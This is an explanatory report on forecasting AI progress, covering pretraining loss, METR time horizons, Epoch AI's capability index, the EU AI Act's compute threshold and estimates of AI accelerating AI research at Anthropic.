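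The timing depends on which part of the record a forecaster extends. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates from fitted trends that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to Pachocki's range would take five or six months at the newer rate and about three years at the older one.

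The chart also plots loss against dates, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished it used training compute instead. Without compute figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs and how much from better data or methods. Some of it might also come from the measurement, because OpenAI tested the models on a small set of its own source code and newer models may have trained on more code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility of a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

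Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss. This objection matters more for forecasting. Pachocki could connect 0.76 with new mathematics because he had already seen the results. His expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, but "transformative" is too vague to identify which abilities to prepare for.

### Equal loss, different ability

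Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code.

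Kaplan compared models with similar loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures, including scores on an index Anthropic uses to combine many tests. The table adds scores from Epoch AI's similar index.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
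| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.6 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. They predicted code no better than GPT-4o but scored far higher. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without this training, predicted code best of the four OpenAI models but scored below o1 and o3. The two indexes agree closely enough that the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests.

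Loss was also a poor guide to capabilities over a longer period. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by about 0.08 and Epoch AI's index rose by 7 points. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4. Its index score was 26 points higher. A forecaster who followed loss alone would have missed some of OpenAI's fastest progress.

Reinforcement learning probably doesn't account for all of the gains. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers also began to use more computing on each answer and to have models write out their reasoning, so the effects are hard to separate. None of these changes affects the pretrained model's loss. Pachocki acknowledged part of this, writing that a model's written reasoning does not lower its perplexity.

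Kaplan had two further objections to a limit based on loss. Developers could change the figure through their choice of training methods or test format, and a limit would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks might be more dangerous. Perplexity can mislead in both directions. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a transformer of a certain kind predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong while still having very low perplexity. The proof doesn't show that such sequences are common in real text, so it is a weaker reason for doubt than the models in the table.

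### How fast models improve at fixed perplexity

The Z example comes from *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, in which Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit on loss would miss. He took 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each one, he measured the loss of the pretrained model it was built on and looked up the finished model's score on Epoch AI's index. He then fitted the scores to loss and release date together.

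Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. This was about 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models as a group (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Loss and date together explained 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov got similar results when measuring loss on code, web pages or a mixture, which makes OpenAI's use of code less of a concern.

If the same held for the leading closed models, a strict limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doesn't assume it does, because the sample is small and the developers of the sampled models were also free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, developers would move staff and computing power to the methods still allowed, and progress at fixed perplexity might then speed up.

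### The 10^25 FLOP line

The European Union's AI Act infers capability from compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks, but can argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies. These rules have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's original timetable the Commission could start issuing fines in August 2026. The FLOP count covers later stages of training as well as pretraining, so it includes the reinforcement learning that loss does not reflect. Regulators can also apply the threshold before anyone has tested the model. But the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, while training methods keep improving. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency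 given earlier, a developer in December 2026 would need less than 10^24 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that took 10^25 FLOP when the Act came into force in August 2024.

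## Task length and capability indexes, 2019 to 2026

Forecasters can also leave compute out and extrapolate the trend in measured ability over time. They then don't need to know how much compute a capability requires, which was the weakest part of the biological anchors forecast, or how much reinforcement learning adds to that capability. But they have to assume that whatever drives progress, including compute, will keep growing as before. The two best-known measures of ability over time are METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's capability index. Both show progress speeding up in 2024, and by late 2026 METR was struggling to find tasks hard enough for the newest models.

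### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model should complete in half of its attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 tasks behind METR's chart as it stood in May 2026. People typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate.

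According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model makes six attempts at every task. METR then fits a curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. More capable models have a larger α, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When p is 1/2, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, it should complete 35% of four-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 24 minutes.

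GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5's chance of success varied widely among tasks near that length, rather than being even on each one. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long an AI can work by itself. The AI usually finishes several times faster. The people METR times are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what someone who already knows the project does in a day.

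### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR calculates each horizon without using the model's release date, so the method doesn't force the growth to look exponential. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small differences in the early data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

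The doubling time has since shortened, but estimates of it vary considerably. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53 (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). In November, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

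| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold | Greenblatt |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold | Greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold | Greenblatt |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 10-fold | METR |
| Since 2024, larger set of tasks | 89 days | 17-fold | METR |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold | Faisal |

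Changing the tasks but not the period raised the estimated growth from 10-fold to 17-fold a year. Over two years, forecasts based on those rates differ by a factor of nearly three.

The acceleration also came later than some people had thought likely. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that more reinforcement learning could produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon almost two doublings short of that.

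### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many tests into one scale. It uses item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. The index can compare a 2022 model evaluated only on easy tests with a 2025 model evaluated only on hard ones if each shares a test with a third model.

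The index scores every model relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed at 130, and GPT-5, fixed at 150, so its points have no natural meaning. A time horizon in hours is easier to understand, but it covers a much narrower set of tasks.

Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October of that year. Its data leave little doubt that the best score began rising faster, but the size of the change is less certain because the earlier data are sparse. The best score rose from 127 in April 2024 to 154 in November 2025, or about 17 points a year. The earlier pace was about 8 points a year if measured from the best model of December 2021, but about 4 if measured from GPT-3.5 three months later. The confidence interval for GPT-3.5's score runs from 104 to 122.

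### If compute growth slows

A trend plotted against time doesn't show when one of its causes is about to weaken. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker tried to allow for this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They noted that compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and assumed that better methods come from spending compute on research. On that basis, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute growth slowed from 3.6-fold a year to 1.9-fold, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the doubling time for horizons would rise from seven months to fourteen.

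In one forecast based on OpenAI's projections of its future compute, models complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than they would if the trend in task length simply continued.

Seven years is a large correction, and it depends heavily on the assumption about where better methods come from. Their experimental evidence was limited, as they acknowledged. Training compute alone also explains the recent record poorly. GPT-5's horizon was 34 times as long as GPT-4's, but it used only a few times the training compute. The companies' total spending on research compute grew too, and the relation may still hold for that total, but outsiders rarely see those figures.

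### Scoring a forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had by then joined METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon of any model would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. As Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised that to 24 because progress seemed to have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

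In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate was already halfway to the median forecast for the end of the year, and the interval extended far beyond that median. Cotra put little weight on the exact number. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had, at least some of the time, solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, though it solved only four reliably. In March she guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. In May, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

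By November, according to Faisal, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the result was at the upper edge of her range. Her March revision looks too high so far, by a factor of at least 2.5. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

Plain extrapolation from five hours in November 2025 gives about 17 hours a year later with the 210-day doubling time, about 51 with the 109-day one, and about 86 with the 89-day one. The middle figure is closest to the actual result, but this is weak evidence that 109 days was the right doubling time. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, says that the choice of tasks alone often leaves an uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction.

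### Why long tasks are hard to measure

No task in the old set took a person more than 30 hours, and few took more than eight. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, its results can't show the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%, and the upper end of the confidence interval rises sharply. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours made with that set are unreliable.

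Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Four human attempts at a 100-hour task take 400 hours, so a modest set of twenty such tasks would need about four person-years before any AI had tried them. Experts can guess the times instead, but the resulting estimates are harder to interpret without human measurements.

Cotra doubts that the idea of a task's length still makes sense at this scale. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, whereas a year-long project usually consists of many smaller jobs. If people could always split long projects cleanly, a model that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing six months of work well enough might itself take two months. The time a team needs might measure difficulty better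 than the time one person needs.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment METR published on 20 November, concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

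By late 2026 the trend had continued on tasks with checkable answers, but models were clearly weaker at work that requires judgement. Developers had reason to expect this, because reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and a program can check code far more easily than a choice of research direction. It is unclear how much of the progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that requires judgement. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move to more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

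### Unequal steps in difficulty

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula, where t is task length, with a flexible curve f(log₂ t) and estimated its shape from the data. The flexible curve can rise steeply over some lengths and hardly at all over others.

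The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task was not much harder for models than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that they weren't just fitting noise, they repeatedly fitted the curve without some groups of related tasks, then predicted the results on those groups. Their two versions beat the straight-line method on all twelve accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, around the time of GPT-4, and the methods nearly agreed for the strongest models.

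This correction has little effect on the overall trend, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched the logarithm of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore measure general ability on METR's tasks better than it measures task length.

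The finding matters more for forecasting future horizons. The relation between task length and difficulty could flatten again somewhere between a day and a month, in which case horizons would rise sharply with little real improvement in the models. It could equally become steeper, and horizons would stall while models kept getting better. We can't tell from data on shorter tasks which will happen, for the same reason that the early values of the logistic map gave no sign of the change at r = 3.

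Errors in the human times threaten the growth rate less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would shift the whole trend up or down without changing its slope, so at a 3.6-month doubling time it would move a predicted date by only about four months. The slope could change if METR's stronger engineers tended to do the harder tasks, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this bias.

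### Twelve minutes or twenty-seven hours

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons bear little relation to real work. He compares them with figures OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the horizon implied by METR's data was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. He estimated a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. That puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes.

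A gap in this direction is expected. METR rates its tasks on sixteen kinds of messiness, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the average score is 3.2 out of 16 and that no task scores above 8. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Faisal reports that OpenAI also found in its own data that models fell short on work requiring judgement.

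The size of the gap is more doubtful. Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into METR horizons, not by measuring it, and the figure is well above the 16 hours beyond which METR considered its old tasks unreliable. One criticism Naam responds to concerns impossible tasks. If nobody could complete 15% of what staff ask for, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its horizon would look very short.

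A constant gap matters less to a forecaster than its size suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or eighteen months at the recent pace, and a factor of 133 is about two years. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, the gap between the tests and real work will widen every year.

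Four months is a short time to establish this, since the METR trend implies only a little more than one doubling in that time. The mix of work may also have changed. Staff who trust a better model will probably give it vaguer and harder jobs, which would hold down its success rate even as it improved. METR avoids that problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are unlike most people's jobs.

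The researcher Ege Erdil prefers to forecast from the difficulty of the remaining tasks instead of extending a curve. His approach has some appeal, because nobody can work out from progress on long programming tasks when a model will be able to design a useful experiment. But people have often judged difficulty badly. Piet Hut thought computers might take a century to beat humans at Go, and Moravec expected conversation to be among the last abilities machines would acquire. A few years of scores on judgement tasks would be more informative, but METR has only begun to collect them.

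### When AI speeds up AI research

If AI does part of the research that improves AI, the trend could steepen. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure this effect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

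Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Its scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

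The index's unit is also a problem, because equal steps on a scale need not be equal steps in difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian's work illustrates. Nobody knows whether raising the index by one point takes as much research at 155 as at 135.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

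The implications depend on whether the acceleration feeds on itself. Suppose research now runs at twice the old speed, and every further two years' worth of old-style progress doubles the speed again. The next two years' worth takes one year, the two after that take six months, then three months, and so on:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years.

If the first doubling of research speed takes a year and each later doubling requires the same amount of progress, then in theory progress becomes unlimited within two years. If each doubling instead requires twice as much progress as the one before, because the easy discoveries run out, every doubling takes a year, and research speeds up exponentially but never becomes infinitely fast. A single estimate of the present speed is consistent with both scenarios.

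*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) considers the first possibility and finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had said it might soon meet that definition, and Cotra thinks it already has. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This doesn't rule out a bottleneck, especially since the observations cover only a single year.

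METR's estimate immediately changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, in 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, five months ahead of that scenario. They then used several methods to forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it.

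| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in judging which research to do | July to September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing benefit to research of each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

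Before METR's report, Kokotajlo was the most bullish of the forecasters and gave a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. Afterwards, all of them expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them extend about a year of data from a few companies, and METR's report influenced the group more than any other source. The group's own model had also failed a test, because in August even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Keeping only the runs that match that speedup selects those in which AI's help with research has grown unusually fast. If the true speedup is 1.3, at the low end of METR's range, the selection is a mistake and February 2027 is much too early. When the group also required the runs to match a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the dates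 moved later.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model assumes that better methods always require more compute, which rules out a runaway of this kind. If compute growth slowed while AI took over more of the research, growth in horizons would also slow under their model, whereas in a runaway the doubling time would keep getting shorter.
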